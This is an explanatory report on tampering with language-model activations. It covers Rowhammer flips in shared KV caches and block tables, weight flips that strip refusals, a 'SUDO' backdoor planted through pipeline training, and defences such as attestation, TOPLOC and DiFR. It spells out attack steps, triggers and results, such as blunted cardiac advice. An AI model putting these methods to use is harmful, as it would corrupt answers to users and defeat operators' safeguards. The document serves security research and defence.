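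The timing of a flip matters too. In the multiple-choice tests, the model's first token was its answer, so later flips could not change it. In one mathematics problem, flips at most steps of a long answer had almost no effect, but flips at two steps caused wrong answers up to 10% of the time. The researchers think such steps may produce numbers that the rest of the calculation depends on.

Later layers can also correct an error. Huang and colleagues found that flips in the last three or four layers did slightly more damage than flips in earlier layers, probably because fewer layers remained to dampen them. But Chai and colleagues found that the first layer was the most fragile in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In all six of their models, the final matrix that produces the output scores was the most vulnerable component, and the steps that rescale activations to a normal range were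 the least vulnerable.

### A flip in a shared system prompt

An error lasts longer if it occurs in a prefix cache. Many services put the same system prompt (the operator's instructions) before every user's question and reuse its cached copy, so one flipped bit in that copy can affect every user.

In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) simulated bit flips in Qwen3-8B's KV cache, using a system prompt of about 100 tokens. Over 2,400 trials, they flipped each of the 16 bits in turn in randomly chosen cached values. At 13 of the 16 positions, the answers almost always stayed coherent, though some changed. In one answer, the example of an atom's name changed from "Helium" to "Oxygen". Most incoherent answers came from flipping the top exponent bit.

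Requests with a different system prompt were unaffected. The effect on requests that shared the damaged system prompt showed no sign of fading over 100 further requests.

A flipped bit can change a model's answer without making it wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured changed answers and wrong answers separately on the same model. They flipped either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit at 30 places in the cache and tested each flip on questions that the model normally answered correctly, for a total of 188,340 combinations of flip and question. The table gives the results for the mantissa bit. Those for the sign bit were similar.

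| Task | Answers that changed | Changed answers that became wrong | All answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 2.3% | 0.29% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice reasoning) | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers, held-out questions) | 0.53% | 59% | 0.31% |

A flip spoiled about three correct answers in a thousand on both tasks, despite the gap between 2.3% and 59%, because trivia answers rarely changed. The high share for trivia makes sense, since changing a one-word answer usually makes it a different answer, while a program can be written in many ways and still work. Strict scoring also inflated the 59% figure by rejecting answers such as "Tamar River" where "Tamar" was expected. When the researchers judged the answers themselves, the share was 47%.

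Some of the changes are no worse than ordinary variation. Grouping the same requests into different batches, without flipping a bit, changed 11% of the programming answers but made none of them wrong. On MMLU-Pro, regrouping made 1.5% of answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip.

The flips mostly caused wrong answers on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway. On TriviaQA, all the damage was on 11% of the questions. An attacker therefore couldn't choose whose answer to spoil or what the wrong answer would say. The researchers also tried medical requests that the system prompt told the model to refuse. With 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, the model refused and then made a medical claim, but only on two of the requests.

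The total damage depends on how many requests read the faulty cached copy. The paper cites records from a large provider in which some system prompts stayed in use for up to 1,200 minutes. If 100,000 trivia questions used the faulty copy in that time, about 310 correct answers would become wrong. The operator would have trouble noticing these errors because they would look like the model's usual mistakes.

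All these flips were simulated in software. The researchers assumed that the attacker could choose which bit of a number to flip, but not which number. Nobody has shown that Rowhammer can flip a bit in a long-lived shared cache. In April 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers and proposed a patch. The maintainers declined the report because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. The proposed check computes a checksum, a short number derived from the cached data, and verifies it before each use. It caught all 120 flips in a test.

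### One bit that chooses the answer

A flip gives far more control if the attacker can also choose which number it hits. *CacheTrap* tested this on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning each one on tasks with four to six possible answers. A single flip in the cached values of the prompt's last token made the model give the attacker's chosen answer at least 97% of the time, whatever the question was. For most target answers, the rate was 100%.

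Sensitive places found in a public model also work as targets in the victim's model, because certain positions consistently hold large numbers and fine-tuning mostly doesn't move them. In Llama-3.1-8B, searches with two different sets of public questions found the same four places, which also worked as targets in two fine-tuned versions of the model.

*CacheTrap* says an attacker needs to know only the victim model's architecture, but it tested the attack on fine-tuned versions of the public models. The results therefore don't show that the attack would work on a model with the same architecture that was trained from scratch. The tasks also suited the attack because it had to change only one token. A flip like this might be useful against a model that makes approve-or-reject decisions, but there is no evidence that it could produce a particular lie in a long answer.

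The physical evidence is less clear than the simulated results. The researchers repeated the GPUHammer test on an RTX A6000 and got one bit to flip in two separate runs. They calculate that an attacker would have time to flip a bit during a real request, because processing a 512-token prompt took about 226 milliseconds and causing a flip took 23 to 32 milliseconds.

They also say that they carried out the complete attack by physically flipping the target bit in the cache, and that it succeeded every time. But the details conflict. They call the flipped bit the top exponent bit, while the memory location they give for their repeatable flip corresponds, in the usual numbering, to a mantissa bit. Later papers also disagree about what was physically tested. Yamamoto and Matsuura say the work tested the whole attack physically, but Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, say only that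 the work separately reproduced GPUHammer's test. The safest conclusion is that simulations support the effect on the model well, but the physical attack needs a clearer demonstration.

### Reading from someone else's cache

The attack in *BlockJack* changes which cached keys and values a request reads, without altering the keys and values themselves. vLLM numbers its cache blocks and keeps a table of which ones belong to each request. Suppose a patient's symptoms are in block 12, which is 1100 in binary. If the last bit of that table entry flips, it becomes 1101, and the patient's request reads block 13 instead. If block 13 holds the attacker's text, the model uses that text to answer the patient's question.

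This gives the attacker more control than damaging a number, because the model computed the replacement keys and values from text the attacker wrote. The attacker doesn't need the weights or a steering vector. If the flip is instead in the attacker's own table entry, the attacker's request reads the victim's block, and the reply can reveal what the victim wrote. In one example, a request about flu returned advice on treating the victim's lung cancer.

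Wang and colleagues tested the effect on answers by simulating the attack on seven open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 248 medical scenarios they built from real patient messages. In each scenario, the attacker described a harmless version of the patient's complaint. One patient reported crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats. The normal answer included advice to get immediate medical attention and mentioned a possible heart attack. After the switch, the answer was that the pain seemed related to food and stress, and it no longer included advice to seek help immediately.

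Five other language models judged the answers. An attack counted as a success if the advice became less urgent but still seemed to fit the patient's question. Attacks succeeded in 5.2% to 41.1% of scenarios, depending on the model and the judge.

The judges disagreed widely. For Llama-3.2-1B, one put the rate at 5.2% and another at 31.9% for the same answers. For Gemma-2-9B, the estimates ranged from 30.2% to 41.1%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but every judge found successful attacks on every model.

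The researchers then caused the flips physically, on a desktop computer rather than a GPU. The computer had an Intel Core i5-6400 processor and 16 GB of DDR4 memory, and ran Llama-3.2-1B on the CPU version of vLLM. They made 20 attempts of up to 90 minutes each and checked the model's reply for an expected marker, but did not repeat the medical tests. The attack changed the victim's answer in eight of ten attempts and revealed the victim's text in three of ten.

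The researchers made this easier than a real attack would be. They used a kernel module, which is code with full control of the operating system, to move the table to a part of memory with a weak bit. A method that doesn't need this privilege put the table in the right place in only 36 of 302 tries. The researchers also paused the model during hammering because it otherwise competed with the attack for access to memory.

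The attacker must also predict the block numbers, which is practical on a server that has recently started. Once the server has used all its blocks, the attacker has to guess and may redirect a stranger's request instead. By default on most GPU models, recent versions of vLLM keep the table in GPU memory, where Wang and colleagues did not attempt a physical attack.

vLLM's developers confirmed this vulnerability in September 2026, a week after the researchers reported it. They and the developers of Sonar, a serving program derived from vLLM, proposed similar patches. The server keeps a second record of the blocks assigned to each request and refuses to use a table entry that doesn't match it. In tests, both patches stopped the corrupted entries and let normal requests through, though the check takes some extra time. The researchers also reproduced the attack in software on SGLang and reported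 it to the developers, but *BlockJack* doesn't mention a fix.

### Activations or weights?

An attacker could flip bits in the weights instead. Weights stay at the same place in memory while the model is loaded, so the attacker has plenty of time to hit them. In simulation, *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo et al., 2024) made ten open models comply with 80–98% of harmful requests by flipping 5 to 25 bits in their weights. Using real Rowhammer flips on an RTX A6000 with error correction off, it made five models comply with 69–91%.

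Random flips also tend to do more damage in weights than in the cache. Huang and colleagues tested both on science questions, flipping bits while the models processed the prompt. A flip in a weight lowered accuracy by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 to 0.8 for a flip in the cache.

When many weights are faulty, the damage becomes obvious. In simulations reported in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), low error rates mostly caused faulty reasoning in fluent text, while high rates produced meaningless tokens. On programming tasks, this shift occurred when the rate rose above one flipped bit in a billion, or about 110 flips in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. Error-corrected memory in data centres typically has an error rate 100 to 1,000 times lower than that.

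| What the flip changes | Who is affected | How long it lasts | Physical demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached number in one request | That user | Until the request ends | Unclear |
| Cached number in a shared system prompt | Everyone whose request uses that prompt | Until the server discards the cache | None |
| Entry in the block table | Usually one user | Until the request ends | On a desktop processor, with help |
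| Weights | Everyone who uses the model | Until the operator reloads it | On an RTX A6000 |

The best target depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to remove a service's refusals for everyone would flip bits in the weights, since the change lasts and doesn't have to be timed to a particular request. If the model is open, the attacker can also work out in advance which bits to flip. But someone who only wants harmful answers can get them more easily by running their own copy of an open model, so attacking the service's weights makes sense mainly when the aim is to harm the operator or its users, or when the operator has a private version of the model.

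An attacker who wanted to change what one person is told would prefer to tamper with the block table. Other users would notice nothing, the change would disappear when the request ended, and checking the weights wouldn't reveal it. But the attacker would have to know when the victim was using the service and roughly what they would ask. Flipping a number in a shared system prompt is a poor way to influence anyone because the attacker can't control the result, but it might appeal to someone who wants to make a service slightly less reliable without being caught.

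On a vulnerable workstation card, the page tables are usually a better target than any of these, because corrupting them gives the attacker control of all the card's memory. Flipping a bit in a single activation is worthwhile only if the attacker can't reach the page tables or needs to leave as little evidence as possible.

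## Can participants tamper with activations during shared training?

When several parties train a language model together and each holds some of its layers, any of them can corrupt the finished model. In experiments, researchers have ruined models this way and planted a backdoor in one that otherwise trained normally. Some of these training runs are open to the public, so an attacker may not need to break in. No attack on a public run seems to have been reported.

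Because a false activation changes the weights during training, its effect can last after the attacker has left.

### One training step with several owners

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the training text. In pipeline-parallel training, each machine holds one stage of the model, and a single step works as follows:

1. The first stage turns a batch of text into activations and sends them to the next stage.
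2. Each later stage runs its own layers on what it receives and sends the result on.
3. The last stage compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes the loss.
4. Gradients then travel back through the stages. They tell each stage how a small change in its output would affect the loss.
5. Each stage uses the gradients it receives to update its own weights.

Split learning divides training between a client with private data and a server with more computing power, in the same two layouts as split inference. A client that runs only the first layers must also send the server the correct outputs, as Liu, Wang and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). For a language model, these outputs are the training text shifted by one token, so the server learns the private data. The U-shaped layout, which also keeps the last layers on the client,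 protects the text but doubles the traffic.

A stage with a single weight w shows why tampering lasts. It receives an activation h, outputs w · h, gets back a gradient g and updates its weight:

w ← w − η · g · h

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Suppose w = 2, h = 3 and η = 0.1, so the output is 6. If the right output is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, then g = 6 − 5 = 1 and w becomes 1.7. The next time the stage receives a 3, it outputs 5.1, which is nearly right.

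If the previous stage sends −3 instead, the output is −6, g is −11 and w becomes −1.3, so the stage will then output −3.9 when it receives the correct input of 3. A false gradient does similar damage. If the next stage sends back −1 instead of 1, w rises to 2.3 and the output to 6.9. Further honest training would tend to correct either error, so an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep interfering or make a change that doesn't show up on the training data.

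In federated learning, each party trains a complete copy of the model, or a complete set of small adapters, and sends only its weight updates to a server, which averages them. Nobody receives anyone else's activations, but a participant can still harm the shared model by sending false updates. In *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced a shared model's accuracy by up to 26% with updates that common filters did not flag.

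### Ruining the model

Lu, Dai and colleagues ran an early study of attacks on pipeline training, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), later revised as *Position* (2024). They fine-tuned models split across six machines. The attacker could control any one stage except the first and last, and interfered in a fixed share of the training steps. One attack reversed the sign of every activation the stage sent forward. The other replaced the gradients the stage sent back with random noise.

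The table gives each model's perplexity after training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model and text | No attack | Activations, 30% of steps | Activations, 70% | Gradients, 30% | Gradients, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, WikiText | 30 | 25 | 52 | 28 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | 41 | 38 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
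| GPT-2 1.5B, WikiText | 40 | 56 | 2,504 | 25 | 788 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, OpenWebText | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

Interfering in 70% of training steps usually ruined the model. At 30%, some attacked models performed better than the unattacked ones. The researchers suspect that the unattacked models had overfitted from training too long, which makes them a poor baseline for measuring small effects. The large effects are clear, but anyone monitoring the loss would notice them.

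Three of the same researchers later argued that whoever organises the training would probably detect this kind of tampering. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) therefore studied a malicious stage that only reads the data passing through it and sends it on unchanged, which leaves the training unaffected. The malicious stage, the third of six, recovered private emails from GPT2-XL's training data with 62% accuracy.

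### Planting a backdoor

An attacker can also change a model without noticeably raising its loss. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first backdoor attack on pipeline training. They split Llama-3.2 1B Instruct into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker held only the second stage, never saw the text, and aimed to make the finished model answer harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

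Before the run, the attacker used a public copy of the model to train a harmful version of that one stage. During the run, the attacker gradually added the difference between the harmful and original versions to the stage's weights. The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that included the trigger, while a model fine-tuned without the attack answered about 20%. The loss on held-out finance conversations barely changed.

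The researchers then gave the model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of requests. When the attacker added the whole change at the start instead, the same safety training removed it.

The attacker in this experiment edited the weights of their stage but didn't falsify any messages. The stage computed its activations correctly from the edited weights. Someone who holds a stage can always edit its weights, and this is simpler than working out which false activations would push other people's layers towards a chosen goal.

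The experiment used one small model, with a single machine holding each stage. In some public runs, several machines hold copies of the same stage and regularly average part of their weights. Averaging would spread the attacker's change to the honest copies but also dilute it, and the experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive.

Attackers in split learning have more reason to falsify the activations they send, because the layers they want to change belong to someone else. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which a client alters the activations it uploads so that the server's layers learn to give a chosen output when a trigger appears. In one, VILLAIN, the client leaves its raw data unchanged and tunes the false activations to avoid detection.

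An attacker who controls the server can also target the client. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) explains how the attacker can steer the client's training until the client's layers produce the features the attacker wants, including features that encode a backdoor. These attacks show that false activations and gradients can plant a specific behaviour, but they aim at a chosen prediction or class, which is a much simpler target than a language model's long answers.

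### What the defences catch

Operators of federated learning often look for bad updates by comparing the updates that different participants send. Lu and colleagues point out that this comparison isn't possible in a pipeline with one machine per stage, because each machine does a different job.

In Lu and colleagues' solution, each stage keeps a copy of the previous stage's layers and uses it to recompute and check the activations it receives. An attacker could send a false input together with the output that matches it, so each stage also sends its output directly to the stage two places ahead. Lu and colleagues say this detects every attack, but they base that claim on a logical argument that assumes only one dishonest stage, and they did not test detection separately. Narrowing the culprit down to two stages also requires a central server that everyone trusts.

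Duplication might miss a backdoor like the one Ersoy and colleagues planted. If the checking machine copies updated weights from the stage it is checking, it will copy the attacker's changes too, and the outputs will match. To avoid this, the checking machine would have to compute every update itself.

Duplication is also expensive. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, estimate that it would halve the speed of one of their training runs, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second. They propose comparing each machine's messages with what its stage normally sends. Trusted verifiers between the stages keep a running average m of the activations:

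m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · (average of the stage's current outputs)

A verifier flags a message that is unusually far from m by any of four measures, and it treats gradients similarly. It normally bans a machine after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is extreme.

The researchers tested this on a 600-million-parameter model with 16 stages and eight machines per stage. A quarter of the machines at each stage were malicious. The table shows some of the results.

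| What the attackers sent | Final loss without the check | Final loss with it | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | 3.82 | 3.82 | None to catch |
| Activations of all zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Gradients of all ones | 10.63 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients replaced with noise that imitates normal values | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
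| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

A loss of 11.76 is about what a model would get by guessing randomly among the 128,000 or so tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. The check prevented all the worst damage, but it missed every attacker who flipped a few gradient signs. Those attacks left the model's perplexity nearly a fifth higher than normal.

The check was less consistent on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It caught none of the attackers who added random noise to their activations. When attackers sent old activations, it caught them all, but only 37.5% of the machines it flagged were malicious.

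Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attackers who escape detection can do little harm because they have to keep their changes small. That is reasonable for attackers who want to spoil the training, since the loss measures that kind of damage. The argument doesn't cover backdoors, which can leave the loss almost unchanged, and the researchers say their method doesn't address backdoors. They also assume that the first and last stages are honest, that most machines in every other stage are too, and that no attacker joins during the first 1,000 steps.

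Defences for split learning depend on similar assumptions. *SecureSplit* (2026) describes a filter that lets a server discard suspicious activations, provided that most of the training data is clean. This suits a server with many clients, but a server with one client has no honest majority to rely on. *ZORRO* uses cryptographic proofs to constrain dishonest clients, and assumes that the server won't help them because an attack that became public would damage its reputation.

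Once someone detects an attack, the organiser can undo the affected updates. Repeating a single step wastes the work already done on it, so Lu and colleagues skip the two suspected stages for that step and pass the activations around them. This reduced the perplexity of a GPT-2 model under attack from 2,435 to 37.

If an attack goes unnoticed for longer, the organiser must restore an earlier saved copy of the model, and everyone loses the honest work done since that copy was saved. The organiser must also know when the attack began. A backdoor that doesn't affect the loss gives no sign of when it was added, so the saved copies may contain it too.

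### Which public projects are exposed

Large companies mostly train models on their own machines. Public projects deliberately let strangers take part, but only some of them split the model.

| Project | What participants exchange |
|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis, September 2025) | Activations and gradients |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | Activations and gradients, plus some weights |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | Activations and gradients, plus some weights |
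| IOTA | Activations and gradients |
| RL Swarm (Gensyn) | Completions, meaning answers the models write |

The clearest examples come from Pluralis Research, which also developed SENTINEL. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's training system and the Pluralis-8B run, in which 330 contributor nodes joined and left over 40 days. The system split the model into seven stages, and each contributor's machine held one. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes another open network and warns that malicious participants can disrupt training if the incentives are poor.

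A program called the Authorizer checks the software package of each machine that asks to join Agora. This should stop people from joining with modified software, though someone who controls the machine may be able to bypass the check. Pluralis Research's *Overview* says that protection against participants who want to disrupt training is "not yet implemented".

SENTINEL proposes running its check on the trainers, the machines that pass activations from stage to stage and are normally under the organiser's control. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, the Pluralis-13B run stopped sending activations through centralised trainers and let participants send them directly to each other. This recent change may make the check harder to add, because the organiser would have to put it somewhere else or trust participants to run it.

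Outsiders may have less influence on these runs than one might expect from the number of contributors. At one moment during the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis Research's public dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%. If that was typical, even a large group of attackers would have fallen well short of the quarter used in SENTINEL's tests, unless they gathered in one stage.

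Attackers would also have had little to gain, since the runs so far have mainly been demonstrations, and Pluralis calls Pluralis-13B a systems test. Pluralis hopes that contributors will eventually share in the value of the models they train, which would give attackers more reason to interfere.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* names Prime Intellect and Nous Research alongside Pluralis as groups that have trained models with billions of parameters over the internet. Participants in Prime Intellect's and Nous Research's training runs have mainly exchanged weight updates or completions, so they have no activations to falsify. The article predicts that trust problems won't ultimately prevent large-scale decentralized training.

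Even when participants exchange only completions, an attacker can sabotage training by putting harmful content in the text. In Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a quarter of the participants added an irrelevant phrase to otherwise correct answers to mathematics problems. Within 20 rounds of training, nearly all the honest participants' models had started to repeat it. Using another language model to judge the answers blocked more than 90% of these attacks, but the researchers couldn't get the same defence to work for code.

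## How can altered activations be prevented or detected?

Authentication codes reveal whether an outsider has changed activations on a network link, and they add very little overhead. A machine that sends false activations is harder to guard against. A user can rely on hardware that restricts what the machine's owner can do, repeat some of the work on a trusted machine, or ask for a cryptographic proof that the computation was done correctly. Proofs give the strongest guarantee, but recent ones take roughly 40 to 95 times as much computation as running the model.

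### Authentication between honest machines

The authentication tag on each message between two machines is usually 16 bytes long:

tag = MAC(key, counter, message)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag computed with a key that only the two machines know. Changing one bit of a hidden state produces an unrelated tag, and an attacker without the key has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing the right one. The counter stops an attacker from resending an old message with its valid tag.

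A tag differs from a checksum or ECC because computing it requires a secret key. Checksums and ECC catch accidental errors, but an attacker who rewrites the data can compute new check bits to match.

Modern processors can encrypt and authenticate activations quickly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that one processor core could handle at most about 13.9 GB per second with AES-GCM, a common method that does both. Four cores could therefore keep up with a 400-gigabit link carrying key–value caches. For small messages, such as a single hidden state, setup took 3 to 6 microseconds regardless of size. That is negligible in split inference over the internet, where the network already delays each token by tens of milliseconds.

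A valid tag still doesn't show that the sender computed the message correctly.

### Trusted hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the operating system can't read or alter. Intel's TDX protects whole virtual machines this way. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs, including the H100 and B200, and encrypts the traffic between them. Google's cloud rents out H100 machines with this protection, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

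Attestation lets a remote user check that the protection is on before sending anything:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
3. The user checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one they expect.
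4. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only if these checks succeed.

Checking a fingerprint of the software that is running could constrain an inference provider, which the network controls in earlier sections can't do. A provider that added code to steer the model would have to load different software, and the fingerprint would change. But the user has to know which fingerprint to expect, so someone they trust must have inspected the software and published its fingerprint.

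The protection slows models only a little if the operator sets it up well. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without it on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower, because the GPUs exchange more encrypted data during training.

Poor configurations lost 30–40%. Each command to a protected GPU took 15.7 microseconds to submit, compared with 3.45 without protection, and a server may submit a couple of hundred for every token. When a test program sent the 181 commands of a decode step one at a time, the step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without. Recording the whole step and submitting it as a unit cut this to 1.04 times. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure, and they didn't measure transfers between machines, such as sending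 a cache from prefill to decode.

Attestation describes the software at launch. An intruder who later exploits a flaw in vLLM could alter activations from inside the protected area without changing the signed report. The fingerprint would include a plugin that was present at launch, but it wouldn't show whether the plugin is malicious.

People with physical access have also broken attestation. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between the processor and memory of a fully updated Intel server and extracted a key that signs attestation reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can run other software while signing a report that describes protected software. The researchers used this to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation too. Intel and AMD say that their products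 aren't designed to resist such physical attacks.

The attack matters most when the provider is the suspect, because it owns the building and can open the servers. Trusted hardware is a better defence against other customers, remote intruders and employees who can log in to a server but can't touch it.

### Why honest machines disagree

A user who doesn't trust the hardware can repeat the computation on another machine and compare the results. Cunningham's split Mistral 7B system has no protection against a cloud that returns corrupted activations, and Cunningham names two possible remedies, repeating the work with several providers and verifiable computing, which relies on proofs. Comparing results is difficult because two machines rarely get exactly the same numbers, even when neither has been tampered with.

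Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between two numbers the format can store, and the standard rule rounds it down to 256. The other order adds the two small numbers first, so rounding doesn't remove them. GPUs usually add in a more precise format and round afterwards, so the differences are smaller in practice.

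Different GPUs add numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) also lists differences in how they round and how they treat extremely small numbers. The order can also change on a single machine, because the server chooses its calculation method based on how many requests it is processing together. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs of the same model on the same input gave different tokens.

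Operators can remove much of this variation with batch-invariant software, which always adds numbers in the same order, however many requests share the GPU. On the same type of GPU with the same program, it gives identical results every time, so anyone checking an answer can rerun the request and see whether the outputs match exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that works this way, in which independent parties rerun disputed requests and compare the outputs. The service needs identical results because even one bit of unexplained difference would make it impossible to tell an honest party from a dishonest one.

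Settings that force identical results often slow the server down. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that common serving programs already give repeatable results without these settings if the checker knows enough about how the server ran the request and the program avoids operations whose order can vary. Cankaya also reproduced the exact results of several NVIDIA GPU types in software, so the checker doesn't need the same hardware. Checking results this way requires the provider to keep and share the necessary records.

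*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to use rounding differences to identify the serving program and type of GPU from prompts and answers alone.

When a computation can't be repeated exactly, the checker has to accept small differences, which limits what checking can achieve. In 2026, Shi and colleagues found that deviations within normal hardware tolerance can disrupt a model's output without being correctly attributed.

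### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the largest values

A provider could save its hidden states so that others can compare them with their own, but saving the last hidden state of every token for 100,000 requests to Llama 3.1 70B, each 4,096 tokens long, would take 6.7 terabytes. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) reduces this more than 1,000-fold by keeping only a few large values from every 32nd token. At 258 bytes per 32 tokens, the same requests would take about 3.3 gigabytes.

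They keep large values because rounding affects them less. Small values often result when two large numbers nearly cancel, so a tiny rounding difference can change them completely. In 2,000 runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values and for 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

The provider and the checker proceed as follows:

1. While generating the answer, the provider takes the last layer's hidden state at every 32nd token and finds its 128 largest values.
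2. The provider encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial, which it stores as 128 coefficients of two bytes each. Another two bytes hold a number needed for decoding.
3. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single prefill pass.
4. The checker finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the polynomial at their positions to recover the provider's values.
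5. The checker rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ. It also rejects it if the remaining digits, counted in steps of the smallest digit, differ by more than 10 on average or by a median of more than 8.

In a simplified example with two values, the largest activations are 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5. Both points lie on the line y = 2x + 1, so the provider stores only 2 and 1. A checker whose largest values are also at positions 3 and 5 recovers 7 and 11, while a checker with a different model plugs other positions into the equation and gets meaningless numbers. The real method uses whole-number arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which avoids further rounding.

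Checking is faster than generating because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

| Test | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs or attention software | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin mix | At least 95 |
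| A different model | At least 125 |

With the limit at 38, Ong and colleagues had no false alarms and no missed detections. But they chose the limits after seeing the errors from the same honest runs, which partly explains the lack of false alarms. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the method works. Their tests used three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, plus Llama 3.1 70B in the comparison of models.

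The researchers expect smaller changes, such as a slightly reworded prompt or light fine-tuning, to be harder to detect. Preliminary tests with 8-bit arithmetic left only a small margin. They didn't test steering vectors or altered caches. A change large enough to redirect an answer would probably show up in the last hidden state, but a subtle one might not.

A matching fingerprint shows that the text and the activations fit together, but not that the model chose the text, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Fingerprinting catches faults and unannounced changes well, but gives weaker assurance against a provider who sets out to deceive.

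### DiFR: checking the choice of tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' DiFR can check the tokens themselves. When a server picks tokens at random, it uses numbers generated from a seed. If the checker has the same seed, it can repeat the random choice as well as the model's computation. Many serving programs add a random number to each token's score and pick the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number

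The temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose it is 1 and there are three possible tokens:

| Token | Score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| coffee | 4.8 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| cola | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The checker expects "coffee". If the provider reports "coffee", the difference is 0. If it reports "tea", the difference is 5.4 − 5.1 = 0.3, which rounding would rarely explain. For "cola", the difference is 4.1. The checker caps very large differences, averages the results over many tokens, and compares that average with averages from honest servers.

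Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens in each of nine configurations. In honest runs, the provider and checker agreed on more than 98% of tokens. This leaves a cheating provider little freedom, but small faults also rarely change a token, so the checker needs many tokens to detect them. The test was set to flag at most 1% of honest batches. Token checks almost perfectly separated models with weights rounded to 4 bits from honest ones within 300 tokens, while detecting an 8-bit cache took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

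The method failed to detect two small faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. One fault was a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and the other was a bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. The method detected both when the hardware and software matched.

Token checks need no change to the serving software, and the only extra data they need is the seed. Without the seed, a checker can request answers at temperature zero, where the server should always pick the highest-scoring token. But a provider could recognise these requests and answer only those honestly.

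The second form of DiFR compares hidden states. Provider and checker use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which shrinks a hidden state a of several thousand numbers to a few, often between 2 and 32:

f = P · a

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so if two hidden states are far apart, their short versions usually are too. Two tokens were enough to identify a 4-bit model. This version works without the sampling seed, but it can't be used to check whether the provider chose the tokens properly.

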